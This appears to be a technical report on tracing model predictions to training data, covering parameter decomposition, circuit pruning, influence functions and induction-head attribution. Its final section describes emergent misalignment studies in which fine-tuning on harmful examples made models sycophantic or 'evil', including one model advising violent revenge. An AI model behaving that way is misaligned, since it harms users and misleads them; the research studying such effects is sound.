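Removing different combinations of the unimportant parts is a stricter test than removing them all together. Suppose one part raises an answer's score by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so an ordinary pruning method could discard both, even though each strongly affects the calculation. If the pruned model must also work with only one of them present, both count as important.

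The stricter test also rules out decompositions that reproduce the model's outputs without describing anything the model does. For example, a decomposition could contain one made-up subcomponent for every training text, each designed to reproduce the model's output on that text alone. It would pass the ordinary test perfectly but fail the stricter one when the researchers switched on subcomponents made for other texts, because these would interfere.

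Nobody can test every combination, so the researchers sample them in two ways. Random ablation picks the strengths at random, while adversarial ablation uses gradients to search for the strengths that damage the output most. The two can give very different results. For example, if 100 unimportant parts each add 1 to a score and another 100 each subtract 1, their effects mostly cancel at random strengths, leaving a total of around 4 above or below zero. An adversarial search can keep all the positive parts and remove the negative ones, shifting the score by 100.

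Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these were used, and an average of 205 mattered at each position.

The reconstruction is approximate. The original model had a loss of 2.71 on held-out text. With every subcomponent present but without the remainder, the loss was 2.72, and random ablation raised it to 2.84. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero gave 2.94, which the original model had reached after 11.8% of its training compute. These subcomponents therefore leave out a good deal of what the model learned.

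Adversarial ablation did more damage. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 when the search for harmful strengths ran for 20 steps. After 160 steps it was 25.3, and the output barely resembled the original.

Transcoders, the main comparison method, needed more active parts than the subcomponent method to reach the same loss, but this gap disappeared when the researchers trained and tested both methods on matching objectives. A more persistent difference appeared when they made more parts available. Transcoders used nearly all the extra features, often by splitting a broad one into several narrow ones, while the number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available grew eightfold. This is some evidence that the subcomponents reflect divisions in the model and not just the chosen settings.

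### Pruning for one word

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the subcomponents behind that prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues left the subcomponents unchanged and fitted new importance values to this prompt. They pushed the values towards zero while requiring the model to keep predicting "her" at that position under random and adversarial ablation. They no longer considered predictions at other positions. For comparison, they pruned again without either kind of ablation, requiring only that the selected subcomponents produce "her" by themselves.

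| Pruning method | Subcomponents kept | Probability of "her", others removed | Others at random strengths | Others at adversarial strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With random and adversarial ablation | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| With neither | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The group of six is easy to interpret. Four of its subcomponents use attention in the last layer to carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost". The other two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. The group also produces "her" for "The lady lost". But it omits the subcomponents that suppress other possible words, so the prediction fails under adversarial ablation. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have the same defect, because the usual pruning methods do not test for it.

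With everything else removed, the larger group makes "her" practically certain, whereas the full model gives it a probability of only 0.586. The pruning objective rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than one close to the full model's. Bushnaq and colleagues treat scores well above the original model's as a sign that a small circuit is unfaithful, and by that standard the group of 150 is suspect too. Matching the model's full output distribution at that position would probably be a better objective.

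For "The prince lost", where the model predicts "his", the same procedure kept 160 subcomponents. Of the 150 subcomponents in the princess circuit, 95 were also in this one, at the same positions. So almost two thirds of the princess circuit isn't specific to princesses, and training examples that shaped this shared part could affect both predictions.

The researchers also edited the model by hand. They chose a subcomponent that is active at the start of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley, and changed its output to strongly favour the letter "o". The edited model tends to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They compared this edit with LoRA, a standard way to fine-tune a model by training a small add-on to its weights. A LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby text less than the edit did but disturbed other text more. One trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the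 edit did. The researchers acknowledge that they picked an easy case, but the experiment shows that changing one subcomponent can have roughly the effect expected from its interpretation.

Subcomponents are directions in weight space, so one could also express a training step as a combination of changes to them. Bushnaq and colleagues propose doing this to find out what a model learns from each step, but they did not try it.

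### Why the same output can have several circuits

Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning 12 times on each of three GPT-2 tasks, changing only the random starting values of the mask. The circuits for each task were almost equally sparse and faithful but differed in some of their edges. The overlap between two circuits, measured as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either, was between about 0.4 and 0.7.

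Better optimization would not necessarily show which circuit is right. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several different circuits in one network can reproduce its behaviour with zero error, and that a single circuit can have several valid interpretations. Those networks were small enough for the researchers to check every candidate. In language models, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) often found alternative circuits for low-confidence answers, and fewer for confident ones. One reason alternatives exist is that a model can compute the same answer through several pathways at once, as in work on Llama-2 7B cited by *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026).

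Different circuits could still describe the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested this for its own circuits, found through different but defensible choices of analysis, and showed that they were not functionally interchangeable. Even interchangeable circuits would be a problem for training data attribution, because they can contain different weights, which different training examples may have shaped.

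The choice of prompts also affects which circuit is found. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing some examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and cites similar results for paraphrased prompts. It proposes a method with stability guarantees, but a stable method might still return the same wrong circuit every time.

How researchers ablate the rest of the network can change how faithful the same circuit appears. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) rescored a well-known GPT-2 circuit for prompts like the one about John and Mary. The circuit's score depended on whether the researchers ablated components or edges. Resampling also gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for components. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual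 Decomposition* (2024), mean ablation tended to give higher faithfulness than zero ablation on two of three tasks. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, zero ablation and resampling disagreed completely about the same neurons.

Adversarial parameter decomposition avoids part of this problem. It weakens parts of the weights instead of replacing activations, so researchers don't have to choose whether to replace them with zero, an average or values from another prompt. It also counts parts that cancel each other as important, whereas a test that removes them together would miss both. But researchers still have to decide how hard to search for harmful combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical case in which a perfect search would reject a sensible decomposition, because it could add up small amounts of noise from circuits that are barely involved. They have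 no firm answer to how much robustness is enough.

Adversarial ablation doesn't resolve redundancy either. If a network outputs the maximum of two activations that happen to be equal, a circuit containing only one of them passes the test, because weakening the other never changes the output. A pruning method that looks for the smallest circuit will keep one more or less arbitrarily, and a search for the training examples behind that one could miss the examples responsible for the other.

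## Why a subnetwork does not by itself identify training examples

Suppose pruning has found a small set of weights that demonstrably produces one prediction. To trace those weights to training examples, a researcher needs a rule for how a change in the training data changes the weights, and how that in turn changes the prediction. One widely studied rule is the influence function from statistics, which Koh and Liang (2017) adapted to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

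### Deriving the influence function

Let θ stand for all the weights of a model, and L(z, θ) for its loss on a training example z. The average loss over n examples is

R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)

Assume training has reached the minimum of R at weights θ̂. The gradient ∇R(θ̂) is then zero, because no small change in the weights lowers the average loss.

Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimizes R(θ) + εL(z, θ). The minimum moves by some amount Δ, and the gradient is zero at the new minimum too:

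∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

For a small move, ∇R changes by about HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how the loss curves in each direction. Since ∇R(θ̂) is zero, and terms that multiply ε by Δ are negligible, this leaves

HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

If g is the output to be traced, such as the log-probability of "Germany", it changes by about ∇g(θ̂)ᵀΔ. Dividing by ε gives the influence of the example:

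I(z) = −∇g(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

A positive influence means that giving the example more weight increases the output. Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing one corresponds to ε = −1/n, and we can estimate the effect as −I(z)/n without retraining.

The formula has three parts. The gradient ∇L(z, θ̂) measures how strongly the example pushes the weights, and it is close to zero for an example that the model already fits well. The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ determines how far the weights move in response. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training examples, because the weights move easily only in directions that hardly affect the loss on the rest of the data. The gradient ∇g(θ̂) measures how strongly the output responds when the weights move.

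Koh and Liang applied the formula to a case that meets its assumptions, a logistic regression trained to predict which of about 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital. The data had 24 children under ten, of whom three returned. They deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, which left four, three of whom had. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one misclassified child, the four children left in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential example. Reading the model's coefficients would not have revealed the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child.

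Neural networks mostly don't meet the derivation's assumptions that the loss curves upwards in every direction and that the weights are exactly at its minimum. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that the loss of a neural network is often flat or curves downwards in some directions, and that developers rarely train to convergence. A flat direction has zero curvature, so H has no inverse. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) treats this as a known general property of neural networks.

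The usual remedy is damping, which replaces H with H + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. This penalizes any movement away from the current weights. With λ = 0.01, the inverse multiplies a pull along a flat direction by 100 and a pull along a direction with curvature 2 by about 0.5. With λ = 0.001, the first factor rises to 1,000 and the second hardly changes. The choice of λ can therefore change the ranking of the training examples. Sindlinger and colleagues cite evidence that such fixes also move the estimate's target away from the removal effect.

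Koh and Liang tested damping on a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, with 2,616 weights. The network had not converged, and its loss curved downwards in some directions. Among the 100 most influential training images, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. But they measured the actual changes by removing each image and continuing training from the existing weights for 30,000 steps, which is closer to measuring sensitivity than the removal effect.

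### The gradient dot product and its mask

Replacing H with the identity matrix leaves a much simpler score:

S(z) = −∇g · ∇L(z) = −Σⱼ (∂g/∂wⱼ)(∂L(z)/∂wⱼ)

This is the gradient dot product. One step of gradient descent on z, with a small learning rate η, raises the output by about η × S(z). The score is a sum with one term per weight, so a mask can restrict it. If mⱼ is 1 for the weights in the subnetwork and 0 for the rest, the masked score is

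Sₘ(z) = −Σⱼ mⱼ (∂g/∂wⱼ)(∂L(z)/∂wⱼ)

An attribution score restricted to the subnetwork estimates how much a training step on example z would raise the output if only the subnetwork's weights could move. With the made-up numbers below, this restriction changes which example ranks first. An example's pull on a weight w is −∂L/∂w, where L is the loss on that example. Training on the example moves w in this direction.

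| Weight | Response of the output | Pull of example A | Pull of example B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A scores 2 and B scores 3 over all three weights. If the mask keeps only weight 1, A still scores 2 but B scores 0.

Whether the masked ranking is better depends on why pruning removed weights 2 and 3. Suppose weight 2 is currently zero but its input is active. Removing it doesn't change the output, so any pruning method will discard it, but the output will change as soon as training moves the weight away from zero. The gradient identifies the weights through which training could change the output, and these only partly overlap with the weights the model uses now, which are the ones pruning keeps.

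The mask makes no difference for many weights. Hu, Melkonian and colleagues (2025) note in *GraSS* that the gradient for a single example is already sparse, because the weights feeding an inactive ReLU unit have zero gradients. The inactive neurons that PruneGrad removes first would therefore have contributed nothing to the dot product. A mask also has to improve on influence computed over the whole network, which can already reflect the network's internal mechanisms. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* cites work on a transformer trained on two modular arithmetic tasks, in which influence captured how different examples relied on different circuits.

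Another difficulty is that a mask divides the network along its individual weights or neurons. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) objects that gradient descent doesn't necessarily follow this division. Suppose the output depends on the sum of two weights, so its gradient is (1, 1), and a training example raises the first weight as much as it lowers the second, in the direction (1, −1). The example has no effect on the output, so its full score is 0, but a mask that keeps only the first weight gives it a score of 1. If the researcher instead described the network by the sum and difference of the two weights, the example would change only the difference and the output would depend only on the sum, so no mask would give a positive score. The masked score therefore depends on how the network is described, although the full score is 0 in both descriptions.

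Hu and colleagues instead use masks to save memory. Storing a full gradient for every training example is impractical for a large model, so they keep only some entries of each gradient. They also tried learning which entries to keep, by making the dot products of masked gradients correlate with those of full gradients while a penalty kept the mask small. This gives one mask for all queries, chosen to reproduce the full network's scores. A mask pruned for one input, by contrast, is useful only if its scores differ from the full network's in the right way.

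Even a random selection of entries can reportedly give nontrivial attribution performance. If someone prunes a network for one prediction, scores the training examples on the remaining weights and gets a plausible list, almost any set of weights of that size might have produced a similar one. Scoring the same examples with random masks of the same size is therefore a necessary control.

### Gradients inside the pruned network

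The masked score computes gradients in the full network and then discards some of them. Khakzar and colleagues' PruneGrad instead prunes the network first and computes gradients in what remains. But those gradients are with respect to the input, and applying the idea to training data causes a problem that does not arise with pixel maps.

A pixel map involves only the query, which the pruned network still handles properly. Training data attribution also involves the loss on every training example, and a network pruned for one query may no longer work on the others. If a model is pruned to the weights behind "Germany", its gradients on a passage about cell biology will be large because it can no longer predict that passage. Those gradients reflect the damage done by pruning and reveal little about how the passage shaped the weights during training.

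The derivation of the influence function also does not hold for the pruned network. It drops ∇R because the gradient is zero at the minimum, but the pruned network has not been trained to a minimum of its own. Wei and colleagues derive a more general formula for weights that are not at a minimum, with an extra term for how the weights would move if training continued on all the data. The standard methods ignore that term because it is small near a minimum. In a heavily pruned network it would probably be large, and the approximation assumes small changes in the weights, so even the general formula may be inaccurate.

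A compromise is to compute the query's gradient from the pruned network and the training examples' gradients from the full one. This avoids penalizing examples for the pruning, but any flaw in the mask still affects the query's gradient.

### Curvature connects the subnetwork to the rest

The gradient dot product divides neatly among the weights because it ignores curvature. The influence function does not. Take a model with two weights, of which the subnetwork contains only the first, and suppose the Hessian at the minimum is

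H = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

If a and b are small changes in the first and second weights, the loss rises by a² + ab + b². Because of the ab term, the effect of changing one weight depends on the change in the other. If a training example adds −a to the loss, training minimizes a² + ab + b² − a.

If the second weight stays fixed, b is 0 and the minimum is at a = 1/2. This is what one gets by inverting the first entry of the Hessian alone. If the second weight can readjust, it moves to b = −a/2, which relieves some of the resistance, and the first weight moves further, to a = 2/3. This is the first entry of the full inverse:

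H⁻¹ = [[2/3, −1/3], [−1/3, 2/3]]

The weight would move by one half if only the subnetwork could train, and by two thirds if the whole network could. When a developer retrains a model without an example, every weight can move, so two thirds is the relevant number for a removal effect. When H curves upwards in every direction, holding the other weights fixed never overstates the movement in this situation, and it understates the movement whenever the weights interact.

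Interactions between weights can also give an example influence that its masked score misses. If an example's gradient is nonzero only for the second weight, which is outside the subnetwork, its masked score is zero. But the full inverse has an entry of −1/3 linking the two weights, so the example still moves the first weight and changes the prediction. Applying the full inverse before the mask doesn't solve this. For a query that depends only on the first weight, H⁻¹ turns the gradient (1, 0) into (2/3, −1/3), and the mask then removes the −1/3, which is part of the effect.

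In practice, researchers hold the weights outside the subnetwork fixed because inverting the full Hessian is infeasible. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) computes influence for attention heads and inverts the Hessian only within the weights of the chosen component. EK-FAC, an approximation often used for language models, treats each layer separately. Influence scores computed with EK-FAC therefore leave out interactions between layers even when no mask is applied, and a mask within a layer also removes some of the interactions inside that layer.

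### One subnetwork, two training sets

Better curvature estimates would not remove the deeper difficulty, which occurs even in a model with two weights. The following illustration is original to this report.

The model is f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Gradient descent starts with both weights at zero and continues until the model fits its training data exactly. The query is the input (1, 0), so the prediction is simply w₁. Consider two training sets:

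- Dataset one has the input (1, 0) with target 1 and the input (1, 1) with target 2.
- Dataset two has the input (1, 0) with target 1 and the input (0, 1) with target 1.

Both produce the weights (1, 1) and a prediction of 1. In both cases, pruning for the query keeps w₁ and removes w₂, because the input to w₂ is zero. The subnetwork reproduces the prediction exactly, and it is the right one because w₂ plays no part in the calculation.

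The table gives the prediction after removing examples and training again from zero.

| Examples removed | Prediction, dataset one | Prediction, dataset two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) only | 1 | 0 |
| The other example only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

In dataset two, the prediction depends entirely on the first example, but in dataset one, neither example is necessary. Without the first example in dataset one, the model has to fit a total of 2 for the input (1, 1), and gradient descent from zero divides this equally between the two weights, so w₁ is still 1. Both datasets give the same final weights and mask, so no calculation that uses only them can distinguish the two cases.

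The influence function uses the training data, but it gives zero for every example in both datasets. For squared error, the gradient for an example is proportional to its residual, the difference between prediction and target, and every residual here is zero. Damping makes no difference because it changes only the Hessian. Zero is the correct value for the derivative, which measures the effect of a very small change in an example's weight. In dataset two, training to an exact fit gives w₁ = 1 whether the first example's weight is 1, 0.5, or 0.001. The prediction falls to 0 only when that weight is exactly zero, so a derivative taken at full weight does not reflect the drop.

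Computing the gradients inside the pruned network gives worse scores. With only w₁ left, the model from dataset one predicts 1 for the input (1, 1), whose target is 2, so pruning creates an error that the full model didn't make. That example now scores 1 and the other scores 0, although they are equally dispensable. In dataset two, both examples score 0, including the one the prediction depends on.

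Dataset one also shows why scores for single examples can't be added up. Removing either example alone changes the prediction by 0, but removing both changes it by −1. *STRIDE* (2026) points out that gradient-based methods and methods that compare internal representations both implicitly assume additivity. Near-copies of a software licence are a realistic example of this problem.

Someone with final-model-only access could see which of the two datasets was used, but that isn't enough to tell whether the first example was indispensable. Suppose training on dataset one had started from the weights (0, 2) instead of (0, 0). With both examples present, the model would still end at (1, 1). Without the first example, the model would already fit the other one exactly at the start, so it would stay at (0, 2) and predict 0 for the query. The first example is now indispensable, although the data, the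 final weights and the mask are the same as before.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) defines the trained parameters as a function of the weight given to each training example. This function includes the architecture, the optimizer, the learning rate schedule and a fixed choice of all the randomness in training. Measuring the effect of removing an example means comparing two values of the function. The finished model supplies only one of them, and the other depends on a training run that never took place. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* makes a related criticism of influence functions, which cannot reflect an optimizer's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others, or when an example appeared in training.

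Real models rarely fit their data exactly, so their influence scores are rarely exactly zero. They also have far more weights than this one and usually many more ways of fitting the same data, so the training procedure can matter more.

### Measuring sensitivity by further training

Wei and colleagues avoid this difficulty by measuring sensitivity instead, which requires only further training from the final weights. They refine the basic comparison, with and without the example, in two ways. Because most models have not fully converged, the output changes under further training even if nothing is left out, so the researchers subtract that change. Because the result also depends on the random order of the training examples, they average over many orders. The sensitivity of an output g to example i is then

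aᵢ = average over random orders of [g after training without i − g after training on everything]

The main experiments subtracted the average result over all the left-out examples, because subtracting the result of training on everything gave very noisy comparisons on two of the datasets.

They tested this on six datasets. Four were tables, and for these they used small networks with two hidden layers. Two of the tables were regression problems (concrete strength and energy efficiency). The other two were larger classification problems, a credit dataset from the company FICO and Folktables, a set of census-type records from which the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The remaining datasets were CIFAR-10, with a nine-layer ResNet, and SST-2, short texts labelled by sentiment, with the language model BERT. They left out 100 training examples one at a time for each table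 and 50 for each of the other datasets, with 100 random orders. This took about 1,000 GPU hours for BERT alone.

To check that the measurement was meaningful, the researchers flipped the labels of a fifth of the left-out examples and tested whether sensitivity could identify the mislabeled ones. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, sensitivity scored 0.995 on SST-2, 0.758 on the FICO data and 0.627 on Folktables.

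Wei and colleagues then compared eight gradient-based methods with this standard. They showed that all eight can be derived as approximations to a small amount of further training. Assuming that the loss changes linearly gives the gradient dot product, and adding curvature gives influence functions. For each test input, they computed the cosine similarity between a method's scores and the measured sensitivities, where 1 means the scores are proportional to the sensitivities.

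The gradient dot product often agreed well with the effects of a small amount of further training, but the agreement faded as training went on, as expected, because the linear approximation holds only near the starting weights. The main influence function methods were steadier and sometimes improved with more training, but they never agreed as well as the dot product did at its best. DataInf, a method meant to include curvature, gave almost the same results as the dot product, typically with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Somewhat surprisingly, curvature helped little, and the choice of the damping term λ may be part of the reason. Agreement improved as λ increased, and a very large λ makes an influence function approach a rescaled dot product.

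Agreement was much lower on images and text for all the methods. Wei and colleagues concede that one might not call the scores similar at all in these two cases, which are the closest to a language model. On SST-2, nearly all the measured sensitivities were close to zero, and the same two training texts, "a fresh infusion" and "outnumber the hits by three-to-one", were the most influential for almost every test input. There were only 50 candidates, so it may just be that none of the others had much to do with any test input. But the result also suggests that sensitivity can pick out examples that matter for the task in general rather than for one prediction. Input-specific pruning might improve this kind of result.

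The researchers also retrained from scratch on the two regression tables, leaving out one example at a time, and found that the scores were nearly uncorrelated with the results. Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86 does not contradict this, since they continued training from the existing weights. Their logistic regression scores closely matched the effects of removal, but the loss in logistic regression has a single minimum, which both further training and retraining reach. Larger retraining tests have had more varied results, but on this evidence it would be a mistake to treat a sensitivity score as the effect of removing an example.

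Sensitivity also fails to distinguish the two datasets in the illustration. The model already fits everything, so further training changes nothing with or without any example, and every sensitivity is zero. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity may be hard to measure when a model has saturated on an example, as it may well have on memorized text. How much further training to use is also an open question. Too little may produce no measurable change, but too much may produce a model no longer close to the one under study.

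Someone without the original training procedure could still use further training to test how an example affects a subnetwork. They would freeze every weight outside the mask, continue training with and without the example, and compare the outputs. This test corresponds to the value of 1/2 in the curvature example. Repeating it with all the weights free corresponds to 2/3, and the gap between the two results would show how much of the sensitivity the mask misses.

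### No study of the complete method

Four searches of arXiv found no study that restricts attribution scores to a subnetwork pruned for one input and then checks them by retraining. The searches may have missed work published elsewhere or described in different terms. Several studies combine some of these elements.

Zhang, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits*, come close in their mathematics. They found circuits in a fine-tuned GPT-2 for prompts like the one about John, Mary and the drink, using edge attribution patching and two refinements of it. The circuits contained 1–2% of the edges and recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. The researchers then computed an influence function using only the parameters in the circuit, layer by layer. But they computed self-influence, which puts the same input in both places in the formula:

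I(x, x) = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

They used it to follow the importance of each token in a prompt through the model's layers. This analysis does not compare the prompt with the training data, so it does not rank training examples. The circuits are also specific to a task rather than to a single prompt.

Chen and colleagues rank training examples by their influence on part of a network, and they retrain small language models to check the ranking. The part they study is an attention head with a known general function, which they measure over a set of test inputs. Tracing where "Germany" came from would require the same retraining check for a subnetwork chosen for a single prompt.

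## Experiments that trace model components to training data

Researchers can check an attribution more easily for a component with a known function than for a single prediction, because they can measure how well the component performs that function at any point in training. Chen and colleagues used such measurements to test mechanistic data attribution, their method for finding the training text that shaped a component. They mainly studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences.

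Suppose a text mentions the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra, and the words "Amsterdam Baroque" appear again a page later. An induction head attends to the word that followed the earlier "Baroque" and makes "Orchestra" more likely to come next. It typically relies on a previous token head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Orchestra" then contains the information that "Baroque" came before it, which the induction head uses to locate it. This also works for random tokens, so the model doesn't need to have seen the phrase in training.

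### Scoring training text for one attention head

The method has four steps.

1. Find the head. The researchers repeat a random sequence of 8 to 20 tokens and measure how much attention each token in the second copy pays to the token that followed it in the first. The average is the prefix matching score, which is near 1 for a perfect induction head.
2. Isolate its weights. The query and key matrices determine where the head attends, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from there.
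3. Write a probe, a number that measures how well the head does its job. For induction heads it is f = Σₜ rₜ · u(yₜ), where rₜ is what the head adds to the residual stream at position t, yₜ is the token that followed last time, and u(yₜ) is the direction that raises the model's score for that token.
4. Compute the influence of every training sample z on the probe.

The last step applies the influence function to the probe instead of the output, using only the head's own weights in the gradients and the Hessian. A high score means more training on z should improve the head's copying if all other weights stayed fixed. Chen and colleagues treat the query and key matrices as one block because they interact strongly. They score the value and output matrices separately, then add the three scores. For previous token heads, the probe is the average attention paid to the preceding token, and the calculation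 includes only the query and key matrices.

The score leaves out indirect effects. A text might help an induction head mainly by improving the previous token head it depends on, and the induction head's own weights would not reflect this. Chen and colleagues considered adding up influence along the whole path, but they could not have told whether a text had helped the previous token head directly or through the induction head's dependence on it.

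### Retraining without the high-scoring text

The researchers trained four Pythia models, small open language models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. They followed the published procedure, including the order of the data and the random seeds, but saved checkpoints more often. Scoring the whole training set would have taken too much computation, so they scored every sample from the period in which the head formed. For the smallest model, this was 1,024,000 samples from steps 1,000 to 1,999, of which they selected the top 100,000.

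They then retrained the models, either deleting the selected samples by ignoring their gradients during training or giving them more weight by inserting duplicates at a chosen step. They describe the selection as at most 10% of the samples, although for the largest model they inserted 100,000 of 819,200, or about 12%. They repeated each experiment with randomly chosen samples.

Deleting the selected samples weakened or delayed the head in all four models, while deleting random ones made almost no difference. Duplicating the selected samples made the head form sooner than duplicating random ones did. Previous token heads behaved the same way. In the two largest models, the induction score dropped shortly after the insertion before it rose. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign of faster formation, but the longer training curves they cite mostly show fluctuations after a head has formed.

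Random samples are a fairly weak control, because most of them probably contain little repetition. The researchers also inserted samples that matched the selected ones in their two- and three-token sequences, entropy and type of source. The selected samples still had the strongest effect. Selecting samples with a probe that measured only where the head attends, not what it copies, worked less well. The ranking barely changed across random seeds.

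A head could attend to the right place without affecting the model's output, so Chen and colleagues also switched the head off in the smallest model and measured how far the score of the correct token fell. Deletion and duplication changed this measure in the same direction as the prefix matching score. These tests are good evidence that the method finds text that helps induction heads form. However, they tested around 100,000 samples as a group, so they provide little evidence about any single document.

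The top 10% of samples held up to half of the total influence, counting only samples with positive scores. Much of the highest-ranked text is unusual, including XML settings files with long encoded strings, program code, LaTeX, database rows and a meaningless string that repeats the same four letters. Such repetition gives the model many chances to lower its loss by copying, which is what an induction head does.

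Chen and colleagues also ran the scoring on OLMo-2 models with one and seven billion parameters. The top samples were again repetitive, but often more loosely, such as alphabetical word lists, tables of monthly figures and lists of television episodes. Scoring the seven-billion-parameter model took 384 GPU-hours, about 33 times as many as the smallest Pythia, a model with 1/500 as many parameters. The researchers did not retrain the OLMo-2 models because of the cost, so these results show only that the method runs at that scale and returns plausible text.

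### A change in speed more than in outcome

The heads eventually reached similar scores with or without the selected samples, so the measured effect of removing the samples depends heavily on when researchers measure it. Halfway through a head's formation, removing them makes a large difference, and researchers measuring the effect then would identify the samples as responsible. If they measured it after the head had formed, the effect would be close to zero.

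Other experiments suggest why the selected text is dispensable. High-influence samples were spread evenly over the period the researchers examined, rather than clustered around the jump in the head's score. When the researchers replaced the high-influence samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with ones from earlier or later in training, these worked too, while random replacements did clearly worse. When they ignored the gradients of a random 95% of the samples during the period when the head normally forms, the head's score still rose noticeably.

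Chen and colleagues conclude that induction heads form through a steady accumulation of training signal, and that repetitive text supplies more signal per sample. The 95% test supports this, but a random 5% of the data still contains some repetitive text. The test shows that no particular sample is needed, but not whether a head would form without any repetitive text. The deletion experiment doesn't show this either, because around 90% of the samples remained and many of them presumably helped a little.

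A further experiment suggests that the structure of the text matters more than its content. The researchers gave 2,000 of the smallest model's top samples to another language model, DeepSeek-V3, and asked it to describe their patterns and write programs that generate new text with those patterns. Inserting this synthetic text raised the induction score at the end of the formation period by 10% to 16% in the four models. In the 160-million-parameter model, text based on the smallest model's samples raised the score from 0.508 to 0.558, while text based on the larger model's own samples raised it only to 0.521. If newly generated text works about as well as the original documents, the method has identified a useful kind of text, and the individual documents are largely interchangeable.

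The three strongest induction heads in the smallest model shared much of their influential text with one another and much less with three other heads. Deleting or duplicating samples selected for one induction head also changed the others. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads weakened after an intervention while others strengthened, and one head's induction score fell by 0.26. A model can therefore still copy well even if the head under study doesn't develop, because other heads do the copying instead.

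Chen and colleagues also tested whether induction heads support in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They compared the loss at the 500th token of a passage with the average loss over the first 50. The model's benefit from earlier text rose when an intervention strengthened the induction heads and fell when one weakened them. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across ordinary checkpoints. But repetitive training text might also teach a model to use context in other ways, and the researchers acknowledge that such confounders are possible.

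### Replacing a test example with a concept

An induction head has a job that one can describe in a sentence and test with random tokens. Few components are so convenient, and many behaviours that matter to developers don't belong to any known component. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, compute influence on a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept, such as "evil" or sycophancy. If a(x) is the model's activation at one layer for the input x, and v is the concept's direction, the probe is the dot product

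f(x) = v · a(x)

and the rest of the influence function stays the same, here covering all the attention layers instead of one head. The probe still needs test inputs, because the way a training step affects a(x) depends on x. Kowal and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's own answers that showed the trait most strongly, either the top one or the top five.

The concept is meant to stop the method from finding text that only shares incidental words with the test example. In one case, a fine-tuned model advised a user to take violent revenge and mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech in its answer. To see what kinds of training text had influenced this answer, the researchers grouped the training examples using a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active features, many of them interpretable. Ordinary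 influence functions gave high scores to features for legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence gave high scores to features for slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

The main tests use emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on bad examples from one narrow area makes it misbehave more generally. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on four datasets, which covered opinions, medical advice, code and school mathematics. Half the answers in each dataset were harmful or wrong. They ranked the examples, removed either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring ones, fine-tuned again, and asked another language model to rate from 0 to 100 how strongly the resulting model showed the trait being tested.

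Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait, and training only on those examples increased it. Training on the top 10–20% often made Qwen more "evil" than training on the full dataset did. For insecure code, the full dataset gave a score of about 1%, while the selected subset gave around 10% according to a web summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, also titled *Concept Influence*. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets, but a simpler method was better at finding the opinions and medical advice that made Qwen sycophantic.

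These results come from retraining, so they test causation as well as similarity. But the task is easier than tracing a prediction to pretraining data, because half of each dataset is deliberately bad and a method can do well just by separating the halves. Some bad examples had more effect than others, so the ranking probably contains information beyond which half an example belongs to.

The simpler methods ignore both the curvature and the way different inputs share weights, which reduces the formula to v · ∇L, with the gradient taken at the layer's activations instead of the weights. Projection Difference approximates this by comparing the activations for the training answer with those for the answer the model would otherwise have given. Vector Filter drops the comparison and scores each example by v · a(z), which measures how strongly the example expresses the concept. On 1,000 examples,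 Vector Filter took 57 seconds, Projection Difference 142 and Concept Influence 1,170, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian.

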